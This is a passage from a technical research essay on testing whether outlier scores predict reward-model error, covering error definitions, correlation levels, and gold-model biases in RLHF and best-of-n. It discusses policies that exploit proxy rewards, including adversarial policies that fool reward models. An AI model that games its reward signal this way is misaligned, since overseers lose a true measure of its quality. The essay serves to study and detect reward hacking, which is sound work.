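Supporters of outlier scores can accept much of this and reply that a warning needs to work only in the region that optimization reaches. The score has to rise when the policy starts exploiting the proxy's mistakes, even if it can't rank ordinary responses by quality. The contrast between −0.05 and −0.70 fits this reply, as do the large distances of hacked responses in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*.

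But the adversarial responses may lie well beyond that region. Bukharin and colleagues also trained a policy against an ordinary proxy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. They counted an attack as a strict success if the proxy scored the response above the initial policy's average while its gold score was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. On test prompts, the overoptimized policy succeeded 1.3% of the time and the adversarial policy 100%. When they attacked larger public reward models, some successful responses lacked punctuation or had random text in the middle. A warning that works on such responses may still miss the milder failures of ordinary training.

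The reply is also weaker for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning, which can make distant responses common, because every best-of-n candidate comes from the initial policy. Suppose the reference set is a sample from that policy and the alarm flags the most distant 1% of responses. At n = 10, fewer than one prompt in ten has a candidate that could trigger the alarm. At n = 1,000, the average prompt has ten such candidates.

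Optimization also favours overrated responses that look ordinary. With a KL penalty of weight λ, the optimal policy multiplies each response's initial probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the proxy reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose two responses have the same gold reward and initial probability, but the proxy overrates only one of them, by 2 points. At λ = 0.5, the optimal policy makes the overrated response e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely as the other, even if it looks ordinary.

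The disagreement is therefore about how much of the error on optimized responses falls on unusual ones. An experimenter could test this by comparing responses from a single checkpoint that have similar proxy rewards but lie nearest to or farthest from the reward model's training data. If the errors are mostly noise, the two groups should have about the same average error. If extrapolation causes the errors, the farthest responses should have larger ones, at least in a feature space that captures the relevant change.

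## Which error to predict, and at what level to correlate

Whether an outlier score predicts reward error depends on how error is defined and on whether the correlation uses single responses or averages. Zhang, Ton and colleagues compared uncertainty with the gap between proxy and gold reward, while Bukharin and colleagues compared it with the gold score alone. Gleave and Irving compared it with the error in a predicted preference between two summaries. The same outlier score could do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so part of the disagreement about features may come from differences between the tests.

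### Signed, absolute and pairwise error

Let p(x, y) be the proxy reward and g(x, y) the gold reward for response y to prompt x, on a common scale. The gold-reward error is

err(x, y) = p(x, y) − g(x, y)

A positive error means that the proxy overrates the response. The absolute error |err(x, y)| ignores the direction. The pairwise error compares two responses to the same prompt:

err(x, y₁) − err(x, y₂) = [p(x, y₁) − p(x, y₂)] − [g(x, y₁) − g(x, y₂)]

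If the gold model scores y₁ 1 point above y₂ and the proxy scores it 3 points above, the pairwise error is 2. If the proxy overrates both responses by 2 points, the pairwise error is 0, because the overrating doesn't change the gap between them or which one the proxy ranks higher.

A policy exploits the proxy by moving toward responses that the proxy overrates relative to the alternatives. The signed error and the pairwise error both capture this, but the absolute error doesn't, because it counts underrated responses just as heavily.

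*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows why the direction of a reward error matters. It analyses policy gradient methods, which include PPO, in a simplified setting with one prompt and a linear policy. A response tends to gain probability when its proxy reward is above the policy's current average. In this setting that average never falls during training, so a response that starts below it will generally keep losing probability. An error that leaves a response below the initial average is therefore mostly harmless, unless the response is actually the best one. Underrating a common but mediocre response can even help, because that response could otherwise keep the policy from improving for a long time.

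They also prove that errors on responses that are improbable under the initial policy barely affect training. The proof requires an initial probability that shrinks exponentially with training time, so the result has little bearing on the long runs in which overoptimization appears. It therefore does little to undermine outlier scores, which flag unusual responses.

Absolute error is still useful because selecting for high proxy reward can turn it into signed error. Suppose gold rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy adds independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 0.25 on near responses and 4 on far ones. The average signed error is 0 in both groups, so distance predicts only the size of the error. Among responses with a proxy reward of 2, however, the proxy overrates near responses by 0.4 on average and far ones by 1.6. An outlier score could therefore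 be uncorrelated with signed error on the initial policy's responses and still predict which optimized responses the proxy overrates. It makes sense to report both kinds of error, separately for initial and optimized responses.

### Putting both rewards on one scale

Gao and colleagues aligned their reward models in three steps:

1. They shifted each model's rewards so that the initial policy's average was 0.
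2. They rescaled the gold rewards to have variance 1.
3. They multiplied each proxy's rewards by a constant that made its preference probabilities match the gold model's as closely as possible.

The third step corrects a side effect of their labels. The higher gold score always won, so a lead of 0.1 and a lead of 3 produced the same label, and the proxy couldn't learn how confident the gold model was. For the correction, they used validation pairs with soft labels, which give the gold model's probability for each response instead of just the winner. If Δp and Δg are the differences in proxy and gold reward within a pair, the constant c minimizes

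−Σ [ σ(Δg) log σ(c·Δp) + (1 − σ(Δg)) log(1 − σ(c·Δp)) ]

An experimenter who copies this should compute the soft labels from gold rewards on their final scale, since otherwise the two rewards would be in different units. Gao and colleagues made all these adjustments after the experiments. The timing doesn't affect best-of-n, because multiplying every proxy reward by the same positive constant doesn't change which response scores highest.

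A simpler method gives both rewards mean 0 and variance 1. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, use it because shifting a reward or multiplying it by a positive constant doesn't change which policies it favours. But it gives a poor proxy as much spread as a good one, which affects the measured error. Consider a proxy that equals the gold reward plus noise, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and responses to which it gives a reward of 2:

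| Scale of the proxy | Proxy reward | Average gold reward | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Best linear prediction of gold reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues' recalibration is closest to the last row, although it fits probabilities rather than rewards. The scale therefore determines how much of the proxy's ordinary noise appears as average error.

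The proxy reward's scale can also change which outlier score looks best. Suppose the proxy reward, gold reward and outlier score all have variance 1. The proxy correlates at 0.7 with the gold reward, and the outlier score correlates at 0.3 with the proxy and 0.2 with the gold reward. The outlier score's correlation with the error is then 0.13. Doubling the proxy's scale raises it to 0.27, and halving the scale lowers it to −0.07. A larger scale favours scores that follow the proxy reward, which distances in reward-model features may do. An experimenter should fix the scale before comparing feature spaces and then check that the result holds at another reasonable scale.

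The constants used to standardize the two rewards should come from the initial policy's responses and stay the same for the whole run. Standardizing again at every checkpoint would reset both averages to 0 and erase the growing gap between them.

### An arbitrary constant for each prompt

Subtracting each reward model's overall average removes one constant per model, but Bradley-Terry training leaves a separate constant undetermined for every prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves.

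Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the minimum or median of an ensemble meaningless if its members settle on different constants. They add a small multiple of

( r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r) )²

to the training loss, which pushes the two rewards in each pair toward a sum of zero. This limits the drift, but it ties the constant to whichever two responses the pair contains.

Gold models trained on comparisons have arbitrary constants too, so the measured error includes the proxy's constant minus the gold model's, which has nothing to do with the response. This difference can add noise that weakens the correlation or, worse, create a false one. If the proxy scores answers to tax questions 3 points too high, and those answers lie far from the reference set, distance will correlate with error across prompts even if the proxy ranks the answers to each tax question perfectly.

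One remedy is to sample k responses to each prompt from the initial policy and subtract their average reward:

p̃(x, y) = p(x, y) − (1/k) Σ p(x, y_j)

The gold reward gets the same treatment. The average over k = 16 responses still has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single response, and all responses to that prompt share the resulting inaccuracy. The other remedy is pairwise errors, where the constants cancel exactly. In either case, the outlier score must be treated the same way, because some prompts lead to more distant responses than others.

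Differences between prompts can make a correlation misleading, as research on machine translation shows. Researchers in that field test automatic quality metrics by correlating their scores with human ratings. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) includes a control metric that uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a text the same score. Across all English-to-German translations, its correlation with the human ratings was still 0.262, higher than the 0.201 for BERTScore, a well-known metric that compares text vectors. This is presumably because some texts are harder to translate and the control metric detects that difficulty. Among translations of the same text, its correlation was 0.

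An equivalent control for outlier scores would measure the distance of the prompt alone. If that distance predicts reward error about as well as the full score, the full score may reflect difficult prompts or arbitrary constants rather than bad responses.

DiIanni and Deutsch avoid the problem by taking the differences between translations of the same text, pooling them across texts and computing a single Pearson correlation. For reward models, this would mean correlating differences in distance with pairwise errors. The measure is sensitive to extreme values, so one badly misjudged response could dominate the result.

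### The high-reward tail

Optimization doesn't sample the error evenly. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe best-of-n by each response's rank u among possible responses to the same prompt, from 0 for the lowest proxy reward to 1 for the highest. If Q(u) is the average true reward at rank u, the expected true reward of the winner is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

At n = 64, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of responses. The true reward can fall as n grows only if Q turns down somewhere, and a fault in the top fraction δ of responses is hard to detect until n reaches about 1/δ. Measures of overall accuracy can miss such faults. In one set of simulations, the proxy was noisier on worse responses, and the true reward fell at high n even in a case where the proxy's rank accuracy was 0.828.

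*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It assumes that proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the initial policy. With a penalty weight of 0.1, 63% of the optimal policy's responses come from the top tenth by proxy reward and only 0.7% from the bottom half. In the paper's calculations, a proxy that ranked only the best 10% of responses correctly still gave nearly optimal results at moderate KL. But the paper models the proxy reward as a function of the gold reward alone, so it can't represent a proxy that prefers the longer of two equally good responses.

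Wolf and colleagues look at the tail by comparing whole distributions of rewards instead of averages. They studied iterated RLHF, in which developers repeatedly collect new preference labels on the current policy's responses, retrain the proxy and optimize again. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and the proxies 70 or 160 million. Every 300 of 6,000 PPO steps, they scored responses to 2,000 unseen instructions, standardized both sets of rewards and computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

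MMD² = average k(p, p′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 · average k(p, g)

Here k is larger when two rewards are closer together. MMD is zero when the distributions match. It fell at first, as the policy's responses came to resemble the proxy's training data, then rose again at high KL, most sharply in the first round. The averages did not show this mismatch.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the distributions of proxy and gold rewards and ignores which rewards belong to the same response. If the proxy model gives three responses rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and the gold model gives them 3, 2 and 1, the distributions are identical, but the errors (proxy minus gold) are −2, 0 and 2. MMD can show that the two distributions differ, but testing whether an outlier score predicts error requires an error for each response.

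The tail may also matter less in practice than in theory. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model on public sets of responses with checkable answers. Failures in the tail were rare and occurred only in code generation. A measure of tail accuracy and ordinary ranking accuracy were about equally good at predicting where a limit on n would help. A reasonable compromise is to report the correlation both for all responses and for the top few percent by proxy reward within each prompt.

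### Three levels of correlation

An optimization trajectory allows at least three different correlations between outlier score and error:

- **Across checkpoints:** average both quantities over each checkpoint's responses, then correlate the averages.
- **Pooled:** correlate the values of all responses, whatever checkpoint or prompt they come from.
- **Within a checkpoint and prompt:** correlate the values of several responses by one policy to one prompt.

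They can even have opposite signs. In this example, each of three checkpoints has three responses to the same prompt:

| Checkpoint | Outlier scores | Errors | Correlation within the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.2, 0, −0.2 | −1 |
| 2 | 2.5, 3, 3.5 | 1.2, 1, 0.8 | −1 |
| 3 | 4.5, 5, 5.5 | 2.2, 2, 1.8 | −1 |

At the three checkpoints, the average outlier scores are 1, 3 and 5 and the average errors are 0, 1 and 2, so the correlation between these averages is exactly 1. The pooled correlation is about 0.90, because the differences between checkpoints are much larger than those within them. Yet at every checkpoint, the response with the highest outlier score has the lowest error.

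This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which an association reverses between a population and the groups within it. In *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) argue that such reversals are more common than people think, and most likely when researchers draw conclusions about one level from data on another.

#### Early stopping and penalties

Early stopping is a decision about a whole policy, so the relevant correlation is the one across checkpoints. In the example, a rising average score is a correct sign that the average error is rising. But even a perfect correlation isn't enough to decide when to stop. Gold reward equals proxy reward minus error, so it falls only when the error grows faster than the proxy reward. If the proxy reward rises by 1 point and the error by 0.5, the policy is still improving. A stopping rule therefore needs a threshold,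 which an experimenter should choose on some runs and test on others.

How well a penalty on each response works depends on the correlation between outlier score and error among responses to the same prompt at the same checkpoint. PPO compares a response's reward with the reward expected from the current policy on that prompt, so a penalty that is equal for all responses to the prompt doesn't favour any of them. At checkpoint 3, subtracting the outlier score would favour the response with score 4.5 and error 2.2 over the one with score 5.5 and error 1.8. The score would therefore be harmful as a penalty, even though it would be a good signal for when to stop training. Best-of-n also compares responses to a single prompt, but they all come from the initial policy, so the correlation should be measured among that policy's samples.

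The pooled correlation mixes both kinds of information. It is directly useful for sorting a mixed collection of responses, for example to choose which ones from an entire run to send to human annotators.

#### Averages make correlations larger

The same underlying relationship can give very different correlations at different levels. Suppose the error equals half the outlier score plus random noise with standard deviation 1. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each checkpoint, and the checkpoint averages have a standard deviation of 2. The correlation is 0.24 within a checkpoint, 0.72 for pooled responses and above 0.99 for averages over 100 responses per checkpoint. Pooling raises the correlation because the scores cover a wider range, and averaging raises it further by removing most of the noise.

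*On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (2019) reports that BLEU, a machine translation metric based on matching words and phrases, had correlations above 0.9 with human ratings for whole translation systems but below 0.5 for single segments in translation into English. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) compared twelve ways of computing correlations between metrics and human ratings. Any two of them ranked the metrics differently, and the disagreements were larger when the two methods grouped the data differently.

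For the lowest level, Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, provide a method that combines many small groups. It fits parallel lines to the groups, with one common slope and a separate intercept for each. This amounts to subtracting each group's averages and correlating what remains. In one of their made-up examples, the correlation within groups is 0.96 and the correlation of the group averages only 0.13. If each combination of checkpoint and prompt is a group, the method removes the arbitrary prompt constants and the training trend together. In the table above, it gives −1. (Bakdash and Marusich say that rescaling a single group also leaves the result unchanged, but this is true only of shifts, since stretching a group's values gives it more weight.)

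### Trends within a training run

A shared trend alone can produce a high correlation, as a model trained on legal questions in *Better Call Reward* (2026) illustrates. Its accuracy fell by 0.43 over the run, while its answers became 86 words longer, cited more sources and used more legal jargon. Three early checkpoints had these values:

| Training step | KL (approximate) | Score for sounding like a lawyer | Accuracy |
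|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | 0.890 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | 0.916 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | 0.937 | 0.333 |

Each of the first three columns has a correlation of about −0.98 or −0.99 with accuracy. The step number correlates as strongly as the other two, although it contains no information about the responses. An outlier score should therefore beat the step number before anyone credits its features.

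Quantities without a steady trend can also correlate by chance. In 1926, the statistician Udny Yule described "nonsense correlations" between unrelated series. A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) explains that two independent random walks often have a large positive or negative correlation, so an ordinary correlation can't test whether they are related. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) proves that distance correlation, which also detects nonlinear relationships, has a similar problem, because it doesn't converge to zero as independent walks get longer. Policy training somewhat resembles a random walk, because every update starts from the previous policy.

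This is also why the 150 points that Zhang, Ton and colleagues logged in each run are not 150 independent observations. The policies at steps 500 and 510 are nearly the same, so their average scores and errors will be similar too. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, show that such dependence reduces the effective amount of data and biases the usual standard error. A simple correction, which the oceanography paper *Seasonally-reversed trends in the subtropical Northwestern Pacific linked to asymmetric AMO influences* uses, replaces the number of points N with

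N · (1 − r₁r₂) / (1 + r₁r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each series with itself one point earlier. If both are 0.95, 150 points count as about eight. Even that may be generous, because corrections of this kind are meant for series that fluctuate around a stable level, not for ones with a trend.

To separate a real relationship from a shared trend, one can correlate the changes between successive checkpoints instead of the levels, which removes a steady trend. If the score tracks the error, unusually large jumps in one should coincide with unusually large jumps in the other. One can also repeat the run with different random seeds and proxies and check whether runs with higher scores at a given step also have larger errors.

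A stricter check is to optimize a policy against the gold model itself. The policy's responses will also move away from the reference set, but their signed error should fall or stay low because optimization now selects for high gold reward. If an outlier score rises just as much in this run, it measures drift rather than reward error.

### Bounds and estimates

The theorem behind the last-layer score of Zhang, Ton and colleagues gives an upper bound on the absolute error. Such a bound can hold for every response and still correlate weakly with the error, because the error can fall anywhere below it.

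For example, suppose the bound U for a response is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the actual error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −U and U. The error never exceeds the bound, but the bound's correlation is only 0.31 with the absolute error and 0 with the signed error. Conversely, if every error were exactly twice the bound, the correlation would be perfect, but every error would exceed the bound.

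Researchers sometimes blur the distinction between a bound on the error and a correlation with it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) states an assumption called "Uncertainty–Misspecification Correlation", but the assumption is that a function of the uncertainty bounds the size of the error, which doesn't by itself imply any correlation.

The right test of a bound is its coverage, which is how often the error stays within it. The last-layer bound has the form b·U, where U is the outlier score and b is a constant. Zhang, Ton and colleagues try values of 1, 5, 10 and 15 for b² rather than calculating b from the theorem. They keep the value that stabilizes uncertainty late in training and gives the highest reward on validation prompts. Choosing b this way may produce a good policy, but it doesn't ensure that the bound holds.

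In a synthetic setup, an experimenter can check coverage directly:

1. Take responses from the initial policy and find the b for which 90% of absolute errors are at most b·U.
2. Keep b fixed and measure coverage at later checkpoints.
3. At each checkpoint, sort the responses into groups by U and measure coverage in each group.

If coverage falls from 90% to 50% late in training, the score isn't rising as fast as the errors. If coverage is high for small U and low for large U, the score understates the risk of large errors on distant responses. The third step also exposes a useless bound, such as the same large number for every response, which would give good coverage but couldn't distinguish safe responses from risky ones. A bound is informative only if errors spread out as U grows. In the example with a correlation of 0.31, the 90th percentile of absolute error doubles from 0.9 at U = 1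 to 1.8 at U = 2, so the score is more informative about large errors than the correlation suggests.

This check is looser than the theorem, which says that with probability 1 − δ the bound holds for all responses at once. Testing the theorem would mean training many proxies on fresh samples of preference data and counting how many violate the bound on any response. Both tests should use reward differences between responses to the same prompt, with U computed from the difference between their feature vectors. Otherwise, an arbitrary constant added to every reward for a prompt, which preference data can't determine, could violate a bound that is correct about everything the data can determine.

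## Whether the gold score is right on optimized responses

All of these tests treat the gold reward as the truth, but the gold model is a neural network trained on preference data, just like the proxy. Optimization can produce responses that are unfamiliar to both. If h(x, y) is the reward that careful human judges would give, on the same scale, the gold-reward error splits into two parts:

p − g = (p − h) − (g − h)

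The proxy's real error is p − h, and the gold model's error is g − h. A gold-model artifact is a pattern in the measured error that comes from g − h.

The gold model labelled the proxy's training data, so the gold reward is correct by definition if the question is how well a small network imitates a larger one. But an outlier score is supposed to warn of departures from what people want, and a network's output on strange text may change in ways that human judgments don't. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the setup leaves out any mismatch between labels and human intent. They add that the setup might not transfer to real settings "because there is substantial correlation between RMs" (reward models). A proxy may therefore track another reward model more closely than it would track people.

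### False error and hidden error

In this example, the proxy scores two responses correctly and a padded one too high. The gold model scores the unusual format incorrectly and also scores padding too high. Two feature spaces, A and B, give different distances.

| Response | Human | Proxy | Gold | Real error | Measured error | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
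| Good answer in an unusual format | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Padded answer | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Distance in B has a correlation of 1 with the real error, and distance in A has a correlation of −0.5. With the measured error, the two correlations are swapped, so the experiment would wrongly show A to be the better feature space.

Less extreme faults in the gold score still limit what any outlier score can achieve. Suppose the errors of the proxy and the gold model both have variance 1 and correlate at ρ. Even an outlier score identical to the proxy's real error would correlate with the measured error at only √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0.71 when the errors are independent, 0.5 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.22 at ρ = 0.9. A more accurate gold model raises this limit to 0.89 if its errors have variance 0.25 and are independent of the proxy's.

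### A shared pretrained base

Eisenstein and colleagues show how reward models come to share errors. They selected best-of-n winners with one reward model and scored them with others. The winners scored higher on reward models built from the same pretrained copy of T5 as the selecting model than on those built from other copies. The copies differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. The gap remained in larger models. A gold model with the same base as the proxy would probably understate the proxy's error in the same way.

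A gold model trained on the same preference data as the proxies can also miss their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their RLHF policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences as the proxies, and with a prompted PaLM-2 model that had not been exposed to that data. The PaLM-2 judgments revealed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as KL grew.

Reward models built from different base models have different biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same data and settings, then used them to score one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma version ranked words about love and relationships higher. With 77,000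 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early and then stabilized about a third of the way through training. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs, and reward models built from Qwen still differed from both after that many.

Synthetic setups often train proxies on similar amounts of data, so inherited biases probably survive in them too. However, these tests used single words, and the researchers used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole network. Full fine-tuning might remove more of the bias.

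Inherited errors can also favour one feature space. Suppose the gold model is built from Llama, and an experimenter compares the features of a Qwen proxy with those of a plain Llama model. The gold score is doubtful on responses that are unusual in Llama's features, so the Llama distance could predict the measured error, p − g, because it tracks the gold model's mistakes. Pretrained features would then seem to predict error better than reward-model features. If the proxy also came from Llama, inherited mistakes would tend to cancel in p − g, and a distance that correctly flagged them would appear to raise false alarms.

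### Biases in strong reward models

These faults would matter less if the best reward models were nearly free of bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time (Skywork-Llama-8B in the table). For grade-school mathematics problems, they compared an incorrect solution of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, and then with a 477-word rewrite of the correct one. The reward models preferred the correct solution at these rates:

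| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model gives longer responses higher scores, while the newer ones give them lower scores, probably because their developers curated the training data to remove the usual preference for long answers. Some of the penalty may be justified, since an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the long versions and could have made them worse. Still, because responses get longer during optimization, the choice of gold model could raise or lower the measured error.

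The researchers also moved the correct option among the four positions in multiple-choice questions. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions was 7.6 to 17.2 percentage points for the newer models and 27.7 for DeBERTa. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it was at most 5.3 points for the newer models.

They measured writing style by how much more probable a response was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value, but all five reward models tended to give higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This measure can't fully separate style from quality, because text typical of that model might also be better. The correlation is still a concern when the policy is a Qwen model.

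Other biases were larger. Adding an expression of uncertainty to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored the user's answer on 24% to 63% of questions they otherwise got right.

A larger gold model isn't necessarily more reliable. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a good response and a hacked one, and they scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average. A 20-billion-parameter model did worse on most types of hack than one 3-billion-parameter model. On hacks that remove hedging, a different 3-billion-parameter model scored the good response higher only 21.4% of the time.

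### Choosing the gold model and its labels

The gap in size between gold model and proxy has grown since the early experiments. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Their setup and three earlier ones differ in most of the choices that matter here:

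| Setup | Gold and proxy families | Labels | Responses that the gold model labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Both GPT-3 | Higher gold score wins | New ones from the initial policy |
| Coste and colleagues | AlpacaFarm reward model, Pythia | Higher score wins, with 25% flipped in some runs | New ones from a fine-tuned model |
| Zhang, Ton and colleagues | Both LLaMA | Sampled, then 30% mislabelled | Existing preference data |
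| Aouad and colleagues | Llama, Qwen3 | Higher score wins, or sampled | New ones from Qwen3-4B-Instruct |

Using two model families seems better, because with a single family, inherited errors don't show up in the measured error. However, with two families, the measured error also includes differences between them that are unrelated to human preferences. The pretrained encoder in the comparison should ideally come from a third family.

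#### Deterministic, sampled and flipped labels

Deterministic labels discard the size of the gap between two responses' gold scores. Sampling each label with its Bradley-Terry probability avoids this, although Gao and colleagues tried it and got noisier results. The amount of noise depends on the gold model's scale. A response that scores 0.5 higher is preferred 62% of the time, but multiplying all gold rewards by four widens the gap to 2 and raises that rate to 88%. Experimenters should therefore report the share of labels that sampling changed, which was 33.6% for Aouad and colleagues.

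Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of labels because human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. Random flipping makes obvious comparisons wrong as often as close ones, whereas sampling labels puts most mistakes on close ones. Random flipping also conflicts with the Bradley-Terry model. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, each lead is log 3 ≈ 1.1, so the model implies that A beats C 90% of the time, but in the flipped labels A wins only 75%. The proxy can't fit all three win rates, which distorts its scale. Sampled labels are a better default for testing outlier scores because they match the model behind the confidence regions.

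#### Relabelling the gold model's own training data

Zhang, Ton and colleagues used a gold model to relabel existing preference data. If the gold model had trained on the same responses, optimized responses far from the proxy's training data would also be far from the gold model's. Both models could become less accurate as that distance grows, so part of the rise in measured error could be an artifact of the gold model's own errors. A gold model may also have memorized annotators' choices on its training pairs, so its labels on those pairs could follow a different rule from its scores on new responses.

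Labelling new responses to new prompts avoids the memorization and makes the two training sets different. An experimenter with both sets can then measure the distance to each and check which distance predicts the error.

### What the 70-billion-parameter setup shows

Aouad and colleagues asked how much gold reward a given amount of preference data can support.

1. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt.
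2. The gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the researchers trained proxies on between 600 and all of them.
3. For 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses each and applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192.
4. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that any n achieved.

This peak grew roughly as a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form fit slightly better than plain log M with deterministic labels (R² of 0.992 against 0.990) and slightly worse with sampled labels (0.951 against 0.954). Its advantage was clearer for the larger proxies.

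The formula comes from a simplified model in which gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. No policy that learns only from the comparisons can gain more than

σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2qM) } )

where K is the KL divergence from the initial policy and q is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, more optimization can't raise the bound. If q were 0.01, that would happen at 2.6 nats with 600 comparisons and at 8.7 nats with 300,000. For best-of-n, 2.6 nats corresponds to an n of only about 35.

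An experimenter may therefore be able to reduce gold-model artifacts by training the proxy on little data, so that it makes large errors on fairly ordinary responses, where the gold model is more likely to be reliable. But these errors may be less like the extrapolation that outlier scores are meant to detect.

The study provides little evidence about how the gold model behaves on strange text. Every response came from the initial policy, even in the simulated reinforcement learning, which only reweighted the same samples. One gold model also supplied both the labels and the final scores, so a good fit can't reveal a bias that the gold model shares with the proxies. The researchers leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work. But their test set contains about a million responses, all with proxy and gold rewards, so outlier scores could be computed without generating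 new responses.

### Checking the measured error

#### A second gold model

The simplest check is to score the same responses with a second gold model from another family, preferably one trained on different preference data. If g₁ is the original gold reward and g₂ the new one, then

p − g₁ = (p − g₂) + (g₂ − g₁)

so the covariance between an outlier score and the measured error splits exactly into two parts. If the total is 0.6 and the part from g₂ − g₁ is 0.4, two-thirds of the relationship disappears when the gold model changes. That doesn't show which gold model is at fault. The second one also didn't label the proxy's data, so p − g₂ includes ordinary differences in taste. A stronger version trains another proxy on the second model's labels and repeats the whole experiment.

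Researchers can also keep only the responses on which the gold models' scores differ by less than some threshold. This filter misses errors caused by a bias the models share. For example, the padded answer in the earlier table would pass if both gold models gave higher scores to padded answers.

Filtering also tends to remove distant responses, which narrows the range of scores and lowers the correlation even if the relationship is real. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agree less as RLHF proceeds, so the filter would probably remove more responses from the late checkpoints, where the warning matters most. An experimenter should report how many responses remain at each distance and checkpoint.

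#### Editing out a known bias

For some biases, it is possible to correct the gold model and score the responses again. Fein and colleagues average the last-layer vectors of verbose correct solutions, subtract the average for concise ones and scale the result to a unit vector v. They then replace each vector e with

e − (vᵀe) v

before it enters the scalar head. On verbose solutions, this raised the accuracy of the AllenAI model from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on concise ones barely changed. If an outlier score stops predicting the error after such an edit, the gold model's bias was probably responsible. The method also reduced biases about uncertainty and, in some models, position. It didn't fix the tendency to agree with users without also losing helpful agreement, and the researchers argue that a single direction can't capture model style.

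#### Human and model judges

Human judges can compare a high-error response with another response to the same prompt that has a similar proxy reward but a higher gold reward. The error is probably real if they prefer the response with the higher gold reward, but the gold score is more likely to be wrong if they see no difference.

Labelling only the responses with the highest measured error makes the gold model look worse than it is, because selecting for a large p − g also selects for gold scores that are too low. If the proxy and gold errors are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, a measured error of 3 corresponds to an average proxy error of 1.5. Labelling only these responses also misses biases the two models share, since a shared bias leaves the measured error small. Some of the labels should therefore go to distant responses with low measured error, and some to a random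 sample.

A strong language model is a cheaper judge, but it has its own biases. Eisenstein and colleagues showed PaLM-2 each pair in both orders, drew eight judgments per order and took the majority. This controls for position and random variation, but not for a consistent preference, such as one for a particular style.

#### Distance in the gold model's features

An outlier score computed from the gold model's last-layer features could show where its rewards are doubtful. The reference set should be the gold model's training data, or a sample from the initial policy if that data isn't public. An experimenter can then check whether the proxy's outlier score still predicts the measured error among responses with low outlier scores under the gold model.

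This check assumes that distance tracks reward error, which is what the experiment is meant to test. Also, if the two models have similar features, the responses on which the proxy really fails will be outliers for both, and controlling for one distance will hide the effect of the other. A negative result is therefore hard to interpret, although a correlation that remains after the control is encouraging.

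### Exact ground truth

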